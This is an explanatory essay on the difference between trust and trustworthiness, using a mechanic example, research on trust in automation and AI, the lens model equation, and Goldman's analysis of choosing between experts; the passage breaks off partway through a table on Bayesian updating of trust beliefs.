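# Trust and Trustworthiness: Why Beliefs About a Trustee Differ from the Facts, and What Information Does to the Difference

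## How does being trustworthy differ from being trusted?

Trust is an attitude that people take toward someone or something they depend on. They trust doctors, banks, newspapers, relatives and navigation software, usually without being able to check the work, so they risk being let down. Trustworthiness is the other party's actual ability and willingness to do what people need from it. The two often match. When they don't, a person either depends on someone who fails them or turns away someone who would have helped.

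Philosophers, psychologists, economists and engineers have never settled on one definition of trust, but they mostly agree on how it differs from trustworthiness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, trustworthiness is a property and trust is an attitude, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose a driver's brakes have started to grind. She can't repair them herself or tell a good repair from a bad one by looking, so she has to pick a mechanic. She is the trustor, the mechanic is the trustee, and the brake repair is the task. The mechanic's trustworthiness depends on whether he does sound work and bills honestly, which is a fact about him even on days when he has no customers, and even if the whole town thinks he's a crook. Whether the driver trusts him depends on what she believes about him, and one angry review can change that overnight without changing his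 work.

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI, and found that they often confused trust with trustworthiness. The distinction matters in practice. A company can't assume that customers will notice when it makes its product safer, or that the product has become safer just because customers trust the company more.

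Trust also usually involves a particular task. The political scientist Russell Hardin described it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom someone trusts to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. Most philosophers treat the three-part form as basic, but some, including Paul Faulkner, think plain "A trusts B" is more basic, because an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. Comparing trust with trustworthiness, however, requires specifying the task. If the mechanic is excellent with brakes but hopeless with gearboxes, whether the driver is right to trust the mechanic depends on the repair.

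### What makes a trustee trustworthy

The best-known breakdown of trustworthiness comes from management research. Earlier lists of what leads people to trust someone were sometimes ten items long. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the domain of the task. Benevolence is wanting to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is sticking to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so trustworthiness may depend in part on the trustor's standards.

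Their example is a junior employee who wonders whether to confide in a possible mentor. A mentor who knows the company well and has a spotless reputation may still feel no particular attachment to her, and may use what she admits about her mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the organisation works may tell the wrong person and damage her career while trying to help. A serious lack of any one component can outweigh the other two. At the garage, a mechanic may be skilled but pad the bill, honest but unable to bleed a brake line, or skilled and honest but hurry a stranger's car because his regulars are waiting.

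All three components come in degrees, and they can conflict. Mayer and colleagues describe a capable manager who treats other people badly but has taken a liking to one employee and keeps favoring her over them when he hands out resources. He has been good to her every time, but she may also wonder how long it will be before he treats her as he treats everyone else. They leave open whether she should trust him, and think the answer depends partly on how trusting she is by temperament.

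Philosophers tend to speak of competence and willingness instead, and they argue about whether the reason for the willingness matters. Suppose the mechanic does honest work only because he fears the licensing inspector. He is trustworthy according to what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, because all that counts is how likely he is to do the job. He is merely reliable according to rival views, which require a trustworthy person to act from, say, goodwill or moral commitment. Even a driver who only wants working brakes, and may not care which side is right, should care about his motive, because it affects what he will do when the inspections stop.

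Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model presents the three components as characteristics of the trustee, yet it defines benevolence as the extent to which people *believe* that the trustee wants to do good. The mechanic's real ability, benevolence and integrity need to be kept separate from the driver's estimate of each. Evidence for the model mostly concerns the estimates. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), a 14-month field study, found that employees came to trust top management more after their company brought in an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and that employees' estimates of the three components accounted for the link. This is good evidence that trust follows those estimates, but it doesn't show whether the managers deserved the trust.

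### Believing, trusting and relying

Before the driver gives up her keys, she estimates how likely the mechanic is to do the job properly. This estimate is her trust belief. She then becomes willing to leave the car with him, and this willingness to be vulnerable is what Mayer and colleagues call trust. Handing over the keys is reliance. They insist on separating trust from reliance because she is not exposed to any risk until she hands over the keys.

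Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of how people depend on machines, uses a longer chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See class trust as an attitude, one step before a willingness to act. (Philosophers also dispute whether trust is a belief.) In either scheme, trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

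Trust and reliance do not always go together. A driver whose brakes fail at night beside a motorway may use the only open garage even though she thinks the owner is a cheat. She may also trust her mechanic at home completely but never take the car in because she can't get the morning off work. Lee and See note that machine operators may likewise trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because she takes hardly any risk, since a powerful manager would punish him for harming her.

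This makes trust harder to measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that researchers can observe reliance, for instance by counting how often people switch to a computer's recommendation, but have to ask about trust, usually with a questionnaire. A study that records only who followed the advice measures neither their trust nor their beliefs about the adviser.

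Many philosophers think trust involves more than judging someone favourably and being willing to act on that judgment. People are disappointed when a shelf gives way under a vase, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, and on this view they can trust only what could betray them. Katherine Hawley attributes the difference to the trustee's commitment. A colleague who always brings too much lunch and gives away the leftovers owes nobody a meal the next day, so someone who counts on the leftovers relies on him without trusting him. By this standard, a person can't strictly trust a simple machine. The dispute matters less for comparing belief with fact, because navigation systems and mechanics both have actual success rates that their users hold opinions about.

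### Good reasons and good trustees

Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. These terms come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Trust can have both qualities, only one of them, or neither, so there are four combinations. In the table, each driver believes there is a 0.9 chance that the mechanic will repair her brakes properly. The gap is that belief minus the mechanic's actual success rate.

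| | The mechanic repairs 9 cars in 10 properly | The mechanic repairs 3 cars in 10 properly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The driver has good evidence** | Six neighbours recommend him after years of good work, and he still works that way. Justified and well-grounded; gap 0 | The same six neighbours recommend him, but last month he began fitting used parts and charging for new ones. Justified, not well-grounded; gap +0.6 |
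| **The driver has poor evidence** | She likes the sign over his door, and he happens to be excellent. Well-grounded, not justified; gap 0 | She likes the sign over his door, and he is a cheat. Neither; gap +0.6 |

The driver who asked six neighbours was as careful as one could reasonably expect but is wrong by 0.6, while the driver who liked the sign did nothing sensible and is exactly right. Both beliefs are the same number, so the evidence behind them makes no difference to the gap in a single case. Evidence does make a difference over many cases, because someone who chooses garages by their signs will meet cheats about as often as cheats occur among garages with attractive signs. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, compares trusting badly but successfully to the worst chess player's occasional win.

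Philosophers disagree about what counts as good evidence for trust. Internalists hold that the trustor must be able to identify her reasons, at least on reflection. Externalists require only that a reliable process produced her trust. For example, a driver who has dealt with garages for thirty years may notice something in a mechanic's manner that she couldn't put into words. If her hunches are usually right, an externalist will call her trust justified. An internalist will also want her to have reasons she can identify, especially when her safety depends on the repair.

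A trustee's trustworthiness also differs from how well things turn out, as a case from Carter shows. Inspector Pazzi, who is hunting an art thief, relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, because Fell has always been trustworthy before. Pazzi doesn't know that the thief is Fell's lover. Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray him, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. For Carter, Pazzi has trusted competently and successfully, but his success came from the coin and not from his competence. Fell's trustworthiness that day was 0.5, so if Pazzi put it at 0.95, he overestimated Fell by 0.45 and still got what he wanted. The reverse also happens. A mechanic who repairs nine cars in ten properly will botch the tenth, and its owner may have judged his trustworthiness exactly right.

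### The gap as a signed number

The numbers so far assume that one can put belief and fact on a single scale. Stølen (2019), in *Uncertainty, Subjectivity, Trust and Risk*, does this with two probabilities. One is subjective, the probability with which the trustor expects the trustee to perform. The other is objective, the probability with which the trustee does perform. Stølen calls them trust and trustworthiness; the subjective one is the trust belief. So

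gap = trust belief − actual trustworthiness

A driver who puts a mechanic's trustworthiness at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 has a gap of +0.3, so she overtrusts him. If she puts another mechanic's at 0.4 when the true figure is 0.9, the gap is −0.5 and she undertrusts him. Lee and See plot the same comparison on a graph, with well-matched trust along the diagonal, overtrust above it and what they call distrust below. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

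The objective probability is hard to determine because nobody can look up the chance that one mechanic will do one job well. In practice, the figure is a rate over many similar jobs, and somebody has to decide which jobs count as similar. They could be all his repairs, only his brake repairs, or only the repairs he does on Friday afternoons. Each choice gives a different trustworthiness, and therefore a different gap between trust and trustworthiness.

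Some researchers also doubt that distrust is simply the low end of trust. A driver may neither trust nor distrust a garage she has never heard of. When Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems (a self-driving car and a chatbot), an established 12-item trust questionnaire performed acceptably only after they dropped some items and scored trust and distrust separately. This is a reason to be careful with questionnaires, but it doesn't change the gap between being trusted and being trustworthy. That gap concerns the believed chance of success, and believing there is a 0.2 chance of a good repair is the same as believing there is a 0.8 chance of a bad one.

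A trustor can be badly placed even when the average gap between her beliefs and the facts is small. Suppose an adviser answers ten questions and gets seven right, and the trustor gives every answer a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Her estimate matches how often the adviser is right, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell which three answers are wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, her estimate is 0.3 too low for each of the seven right answers and 0.7 too high for each of the three wrong ones. Her average gap is zero because these errors cancel (7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7).

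A trustor who puts the chance that the trustee is right at 70 per cent in every case lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the cases in which the trustee is right from those in which it is wrong. Lee and See describe a closely related idea, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what a machine can do produces only a small change in trust.

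A trustor can also discriminate without being calibrated. A second trustor might give each of the seven right answers a 30 per cent chance of being correct, and each of the three wrong ones 10 per cent. She separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but she believes, on average, that the adviser is right 24 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70 per cent, a gap of −0.46. She will probably ignore all ten answers.

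### When relying is worth the risk

How likely must success be before relying makes sense? That depends on what the trustor stands to gain and lose. Call the gain B if the trustee performs and the loss L if not, and count leaving the trustee alone as zero. If p is the probability that the trustee performs, relying is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

which is more than zero when

p > L / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, which is 0.6 when B = 2 and L = 3. At p = 0.7 the driver gains 0.5 on average by using the mechanic, and at p = 0.5 she loses 0.5 on average.

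Mayer and colleagues express the same idea in words when they quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition of trust, in which the probability of helpful behaviour has to be high enough for us to consider cooperating. In their own model, a person takes the risk when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, though they give no unit for comparing the two. The formula provides one, but it assumes that the trustor cares only about the average result, so somebody who couldn't survive the loss should require a probability above 0.6.

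The threshold rises with the possible loss, L, if the benefit, B, stays the same. For new wiper blades, with B = 2 and L = 0.5, it is 0.2. For brakes, whose failure might kill someone, B = 2 and L = 38, so it is 0.95. A driver who thinks her mechanic has a 0.8 probability of doing either job properly can sensibly let him replace the wipers but not work on the brakes, without changing her opinion of him. This is why Stølen objects to treating high trust as low risk. High trust means only that failure seems improbable, and risk also depends on the size of the harm.

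The threshold also depends on the driver's alternatives. If a second garage is worth an average of 1 to her, using the first has to be worth more than 1 rather than more than zero, and with B = 2 and L = 3 the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Beside the motorway at night, where doing nothing has a value of −1, it falls to 0.4. So a stranded driver who uses a mechanic she half suspects isn't being inconsistent, because her options have got worse while her opinion of him hasn't changed.

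Trustors can get B and L wrong while getting p right. The sociologist James Coleman modelled the decision to trust as a function of expected gain and loss, and *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes influence recruits' estimates of both. The recruiters tell stories that present the cost of signing up friends and family as a benefit. If a recruit comes to think that L is 1 when it is really 3, her threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.33, and she will join at odds she would otherwise have refused.

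People also don't always weigh p as the formula requires. In experiments from 2017, Evans and Krueger studied trust dilemmas, in which a person can gain by trusting someone who may not reciprocate. Earlier research had suggested that people give too little weight to the likelihood of reciprocation. This likelihood had more influence when Evans and Krueger stated it as an objective probability, and still more when the probability was precise rather than vague. The threshold is therefore a standard for judging decisions, but at best a rough guide to how people make them.

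As a standard it shows which gaps matter. The trustor acts on her belief, since that is all she has, but what she gets on average depends on the truth. The gap changes her decision only if the belief lies on one side of the threshold and the truth on the other. These are four drivers with a threshold of 0.6:

| Actual trustworthiness | Trust belief | Gap | What the driver does | Average cost of the error |
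| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 | Relies, rightly | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.62 | +0.04 | Relies, wrongly | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.35 | Relies, wrongly | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | Refuses, wrongly | 1.5 |

The first driver's belief is off by a quarter of the whole scale, but she loses nothing because her belief and the truth fall on the same side of the threshold. When they fall on opposite sides, a driver makes the wrong choice, and her average loss is (B + L) times the distance between the truth and the threshold. This is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for the driver with a gap of +0.04, and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for the driver whose mechanic is at 0.30. Once she has made the wrong choice, her belief doesn't affect the size of the loss. If the driver with the mechanic at 0.30 had believed 0.99 instead of 0.65, her average loss would still have been 1.5.

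## How do people judge a trustworthiness they cannot see?

A driver can't look up the chance that a mechanic will repair her brakes properly, so she estimates it from things she can observe, such as his reviews, the state of his workshop and the way he explains the fault. Psychologists call such evidence cues. The models of trust from Mayer and colleagues and from Lee and See describe what a trustor does with her estimate, but not how she arrives at it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. They wrote their Trustworthiness Assessment Model for AI systems but took much of it from older work on how people judge one another, and it applies just as well to mechanics.

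### From cues to a belief

In this model, nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, just as nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion. People guess that someone is extraverted because he talks a lot and wears bright clothes, and they guess that a system is accurate from a figure in its manual or the last few answers it gave them.

The trustor begins with standards, which are her requirements for the trustee. Schlicker and colleagues compare them to a checklist. Her standards guide which cues she looks for, so a person who cares about privacy may read an app's terms and conditions while another just accepts them. As she finds cues, she ticks the requirements the trustee seems to meet, crosses out those it seems to fail, and leaves blank any she can't decide. The marked list is her trust belief. It is accurate if a perfectly informed examiner would mark the same list the same way.

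For a trustor to judge trustworthiness accurately, the cues must be relevant and available, and she must detect them and weigh them correctly. Her judgment can go wrong at any of these steps.

A cue is irrelevant if it is unrelated to how well the trustee performs. For example, people tend to trust a machine more when it seems human, but a designer can give any machine a friendly voice, however well or badly it performs. The attractive sign over the garage door is also an irrelevant cue.

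Relevant cues may also be unavailable. The quality of an AI system's training data matters a great deal, but users often have no access to it. The driver whose six neighbours recommended a mechanic had the same problem, because none of them knew the mechanic had begun to fit used parts. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming the trustor in such cases, since she may have made proper use of every cue she had.

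Missing cues are hard to notice, especially when the available ones agree. The Brunswik Society (2022) gives the example of a resident who judges the average temperature of a US state from the weather near her home. The readings there are all similar, which makes her more confident, although she learns almost nothing from them about the rest of the state. Similarly, six neighbours who all went to the garage for oil changes will agree about the mechanic, but none of them will know how he repairs brakes.

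Detection fails when a cue is present but the trustor overlooks it. A company might describe its training data on a page reachable only through a faint link that somebody in a hurry will miss.

Finally, people can notice a relevant cue and give it the wrong weight. Laypeople seem to be influenced more by a few experiences of their own than by the results of large-scale tests, and an early error seems to reduce trust in a system more than a later one. Suppose a garage's records show 90 good repairs out of 100, and then a driver's first visit goes badly. Her estimate of the chance of a good repair should fall from 0.90 to 0.89 if she counts her visit like any other repair, but it will fall to nearly zero if she goes by that visit alone.

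Schlicker and colleagues collected no data of their own to test the model. They also point out that people may not know which cues they used, which makes the model hard to test. The ideas behind it have been studied for longer.

### The lens model and its equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens, with the thing being judged on one side, the person's judgment on the other, and the cues between them. The cues are only probable indicators, so any of them can mislead (Brunswik Society, 2025). A researcher can measure how closely each cue correlates with the truth and how closely it correlates with the judgment.

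David Funder's 1995 Realistic Accuracy Model, from which Schlicker and colleagues took their four conditions, applies a similar approach to personality. Funder's work also considers what makes accurate judgment more likely, which W. W. Norton's textbook summary *Wrapping It Up* lists as a good judge, an easily judged person, an easily judged trait, and good information. For example, a driver can probably tell more easily whether a mechanic is punctual than whether he is honest.

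Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond made the lens model into a tool for studying judgment. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, he also brought in the equation that goes with it. Suppose a driver rates fifty garages, and an inspector then finds out what share of repairs each garage does properly. A statistician fits two linear formulas to the same cues (say, years in business, reviews and tidiness). One formula predicts the garages' real success rates and the other predicts the driver's ratings. The lens equation is then

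r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the driver's ratings and the real success rates.
- Re is predictability, the correlation between the real success rates and the formula's predictions of them. It is low if the cues are poor.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the driver's ratings and the formula's predictions of them. It is low if she rates similar garages differently from one day to the next.
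- G is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if she gives the cues the same relative weights as they have in reality.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, she has noticed something useful that isn't on the list of cues.

Let Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.9 and C = 0. If the driver weighs the cues perfectly, G = 1 and her achievement is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If G = 0.5, her achievement is half that, 0.36. G can be this low even when she uses the right cue. Suppose reviews are the only cue that predicts good repairs, and tidiness is unrelated to both repairs and reviews. If she gives tidiness about 1.7 times as much weight as reviews (with both on the same scale), her G is 0.5.

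Even if she weighed the cues perfectly and was perfectly consistent, her achievement would reach only 0.8, because the cues predict no better than that. She could exceed this limit only by using information that is not in the formula. For example, if G = 1 and C = 0.3, her achievement rises from 0.72 to about 0.80.

Relevance and availability determine Re, since the driver can't judge well from cues that are poor or missing. Failures of detection and weighing lower G or Rs. The equation gives a weight of zero both to a cue that she overlooked and to one that she saw and ignored, but Funder's model separates the two. This matters to anyone who wants to help her, because a more visible notice would help only if she had overlooked the cue.

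*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. The tasks involved prediction in general, not trust specifically. Achievement averaged 0.55 and predictability averaged 0.79, so on average people fell well short of what the cues allowed. Imperfect matching (0.81) and imperfect consistency (0.80) contributed about equally to the shortfall. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but only 0.71 in tasks with more, so having more cues can make people worse at weighing them.

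Karelaia and Hogarth also found almost no relation between how predictable a task was and how well people weighed the cues or how consistent they were. People did worse in unpredictable tasks mainly because the cues were worse. Drivers in a town may keep picking bad garages because the reviews are worthless, even if they use the reviews sensibly.

Inconsistency alone makes people's judgments considerably less accurate. In Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis, replacing each person with a linear formula of that person's own judgments raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. The formula kept the person's mistaken weights but applied them consistently. People did have some knowledge that the formulas missed. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find the cues themselves, against 0.03 where researchers gave them the cues, which suggests that they were using information the researchers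 hadn't recorded.

Results differ widely between fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covered 29 studies and 1,032 people, reported a lower overall figure of 0.42, with results ranging from 0.22 for studies in psychology to 0.58 for those in some other professions.

Achievement doesn't measure the gap, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. A driver who rates every garage 0.3 too high can still have an achievement of 1. She discriminates perfectly but isn't calibrated, so she would always choose the best garage in town but might trust it with a job that she shouldn't have given to any of them.

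### In what sense is trustworthiness objective?

All of this assumes that there is a truth for the driver's belief to match. Some scholars hold that there is no such truth about personality, so it makes no sense to ask how accurate people's judgments of one another are. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, Funder rejects this view in favor of critical realism, which means gathering all the evidence that bears on a judgment and deciding as well as one can whether it is right, while accepting that one may never be certain.

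Schlicker and colleagues also think there is a fact about how trustworthy a system is, but they make it depend partly on the trustor. They define trustworthiness as how well a system's characteristics, such as its accuracy on a particular set of data, meet a particular person's standards for a particular task. The characteristics are the same whoever uses the system, but the standards can differ. In medical diagnosis, for instance, people may want a system that does better than they would alone, so a novice might be satisfied with 85 per cent accuracy while an expert might require 95 per cent. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would then be trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert.

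Schlicker and colleagues call trustworthiness subjective because it depends on what the trustor needs from the system. She can still be wrong about whether the system meets those needs, just as a climber can be wrong about whether a ladder is long enough for a wall. The gap between belief and actual trustworthiness can also differ in size from one trustor to another.

The diagnosis example doesn't strictly require relative trustworthiness. The system's success rate could be described as 0.9 for both users, with the expert having a higher trust threshold because she has a better alternative, making the diagnosis herself. The melanoma example is harder to redescribe. A system for detecting this skin cancer might be 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, so two patients who both require 90 per cent would face different success rates. If nine in ten of the test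 images show light skin, the published overall accuracy is 93.5 per cent. That figure is true, but a dark-skinned patient who takes it as her own chance of a correct result has a gap of +0.135.

Standards also determine what counts as success. Suppose a mechanic repairs nine cars in ten properly but finishes only six in ten both properly and on time. A driver who puts his trustworthiness at 0.9 has a gap of zero if she cares only that the car is repaired properly, and a gap of +0.3 if she also needs it back on time. Anyone who reports a gap therefore has to specify whose standards they used.

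Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, treat people's perceptions as part of trustworthiness itself. They start from the International Organization for Standardization's definition of trustworthiness as an "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable manner", but argue that it is an attribute, meaning a quality that an observer assigns. For example, someone who watches a robot pour a glass of water may expect smooth, human-like movements. If the robot moves awkwardly, she becomes less certain that it will succeed and considers it less trustworthy.

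Their formula for overall trustworthiness is

T = 1 / (1 + |Ti − Tp|)

Ti is intrinsic trustworthiness, the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system really has. Tp is perceived trustworthiness, which depends on how the system's behaviour compares with what the observer expected. These are the results for four imaginary systems:

| System | Ti | Tp | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
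| Good, and people know it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Useless, and people know it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, but people underestimate it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Poor, but people overestimate it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The useless system gets a perfect score, which is strange for a measure of trustworthiness. T actually measures how closely perception matches reality, and it ignores the direction of the error, so equal amounts of overtrust and undertrust get the same score. Bisconti and colleagues write that trustworthiness should rise as a system's behaviour comes closer to what people expect. But if a poor system (Ti = 0.4) becomes better at impressing people, and Tp rises from 0.4 to 0.9, T falls from 1 to 0.67.

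If trustworthiness means T, it already includes the gap, and we can no longer ask how far people's beliefs depart from it. To find the gap, we have to go back to Tp − Ti. Bisconti and colleagues separate these two quantities for clarity, though they admit that the division is contentious because human designers chose the supposedly intrinsic characteristics. That seems a weak reason to doubt the division. Engineers also choose how thick to make a bridge's cables, but whether the bridge holds doesn't depend on what people think of it. Schlicker and colleagues' version is more useful here because it allows a person to be mistaken about a trustee's trustworthiness.

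Research on AI has not settled on either meaning. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found the same confusion that Duenser and Douglas found, but in how researchers measure trust and trustworthiness. They found no explicit method of verification or validation in 34 of the papers.

### How one person's error becomes everyone's

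Most people who use a system have never tested it and depend on somebody else's verdict. Schlicker and colleagues call evidence directly from a system primary cues, and evidence from another person's assessment secondary cues. Each person who assesses a system forms a belief and leaves a cue for the next. For example, a designer tests the system and publishes the results. A certification body looks at the results, perhaps runs its own tests, and awards a label. A manager sees the label and praises the system in a speech, and a new employee notices that her colleagues all seem happy with it.

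Secondary cues save a lot of time, and most people couldn't make sense of a system's technical documentation anyway. But information gets lost as people pass it on. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a designer who reports a system's accuracy but leaves out its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose the system screens for a disease that one patient in a hundred has. A system that declares everybody healthy is 99 per cent accurate and finds no cases. If the certification body sees only the accuracy figure, it may award the label, and the manager and the colleagues may then repeat its mistake. The new employee thinks the label, the speech and her colleagues' opinions are separate evidence for the system, when they all rest on one misleading number. This can happen without anyone lying, although people sometimes do lie, as when Volkswagen supplied fraudulent emissions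 data.

Correct assessments can also mislead, because people have different standards. Suppose Alice thinks a fair system treats everyone equally, while Bob thinks it gives more to those who contribute more. If Alice tells Bob that a system is fair, she may be right by her standards and still give him a false belief. A "trustworthy AI" label can mislead many people in the same way, since each reader may assume that it refers to her own standards. A manager's recommendation can mislead too, because the manager may consider a system trustworthy if it promises to raise profits.

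Errors can travel in more than one direction. Schlicker and colleagues describe a network in which a user's bug report can lower the designers' confidence in their own system and lead them to repair it. The model does not show how often such reports arrive before the original mistake has spread.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Copied opinions cause particular trouble when experts disagree. Suppose one mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need replacing and another says they will last for years. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two ways to decide whom to believe. She can assess the issue herself, which is unpromising because the experts are far better trained than she is, or she can assess how reliable the experts are.

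Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took the second approach. The problem appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Others, such as Tyler Burge, hold that people are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to, but this can't help the driver, because she can't believe both mechanics. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better, and he examined five kinds of evidence they might use.

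The driver can listen to the two mechanics argue. She can't check most of what they say about brake pads, but she can notice whether they answer each other's points. If one answers every point and the other keeps leaving points unanswered, the first probably knows more. But people can learn to look good in an argument, and a well-coached witness may answer quickly and smoothly without knowing much.

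She can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but the strength of this evidence depends on how those experts reached their opinions. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is right as often as he is.

He proves this with probability theory. Call the claim that the brakes need replacing H. The agreement of a second expert multiplies the odds of H by

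P(second expert agrees, given that the first believes H and H is true) / P(second expert agrees, given that the first believes H and H is false)

A follower agrees whether the first expert is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If he agrees only 80 per cent of the time, but equally often whether the first expert is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. His agreement is evidence for H only if he is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false.

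Suppose a mechanic inspects a driver's brakes and recommends replacing them 80 per cent of the time if they need it and 20 per cent of the time if they don't. Before the inspection, the driver thinks there is an even chance that the brakes need replacing.

| Who recommends replacing the brakes | Probability that they need it |
| --- | --- |
| One mechanic | 0.80 |
| Two mechanics who inspect them independently | 0.94 |
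| Two mechanics, the second of whom copies the first half the time and otherwise inspects them himself | 0.86 |
| Two mechanics, the second of whom always copies the first | 0.80 |

A small independent group can therefore outweigh a large dependent one. If ten mechanics repeat one colleague's verdict that the brakes need replacing, and two others inspect the brakes independently and disagree, the probability that they need replacing is only 0.2. Goldman adds that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

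The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that this is a poor default, because people who work in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person. However, a second expert who hasn't worked in isolation can still provide some evidence that the first is right if he goes through the first expert's reasons, looks for objections and finds that they fail, because he might have caught a mistake.

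Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and licences, are a third kind of evidence. Goldman regards them as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials are therefore only as reliable as the profession that awards them. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but that their expertise is very doubtful.

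The driver might also ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites research which found that 38 per cent of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may arise because companies pay for studies when they already expect good results. An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. But both experts may have something to gain, and if a whole field shares a bias, the experts she consults will probably share it.

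Goldman thinks the experts' track records may be the best evidence. A novice doesn't understand the subject well enough to judge an answer when it is given, but he argues that many answers become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will know. The driver can't diagnose a faulty engine, but she can tell whether it starts after the repair. An expert who keeps picking the right treatment from thousands of possibilities is unlikely to be guessing. Once novices have identified a few real experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts have trained or recommended, though some experts are better than others at passing on what they know.

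Novices seldom have records of how often experts have been right. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to check each expert witness's record.

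## What do people believe when they have little information?

People sometimes have to decide whom to trust when they know little about the candidates. A juror, for example, has to reach a verdict even if she can't check the expert witnesses' records. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) objected to theories that base trust on the objective risks and benefits of trusting, because people have to choose by what they happen to know. A driver who is new to town and needs her brakes repaired may be rational to turn away the best mechanic there if nothing she knows sets him apart from the others.

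*Democratic Epistemology and Accountability* (Hardin, 2009) describes a street-level epistemology, a theory of knowledge concerned with what an ordinary person knows. Much other epistemology concerns what should count as knowledge in fields such as physics. Hardin calls the street-level account subjective rather than public, and accepts that most ordinary knowledge is too messy to meet the usual standards of justification.

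Hardin sees close relationships with repeated dealings as only one source of the knowledge that trust requires, while other scholars often argue that trust belongs to such relationships. Early experience can also matter a great deal, because people who have been let down may trust less afterwards and so miss chances to gain by cooperating.

### An estimate that evidence corrects

Hardin pictures trust as a rough estimate that a person corrects as evidence comes in. The Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a rate, turns this picture into arithmetic. A person with a Beta(a, b) prior believes what she would believe if she had already seen a successes and b failures. Once she has seen the trustee succeed k times in n trials, her trust belief is

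(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the driver starts with a Beta(5, 5) prior, as if she had seen ten repairs and half had gone well. The table shows how her beliefs about two mechanics change as she hears about more repairs, assuming that those repairs succeed at exactly each mechanic's true rate.

| Repairs she knows about | Belief about a mechanic who succeeds 90% of the time | Gap | Belief about a mechanic who succeeds 30% of the time | Gap |
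| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5/10 = 0.50 | −0.40 | 5/10 = 0.50 | +0.20 |
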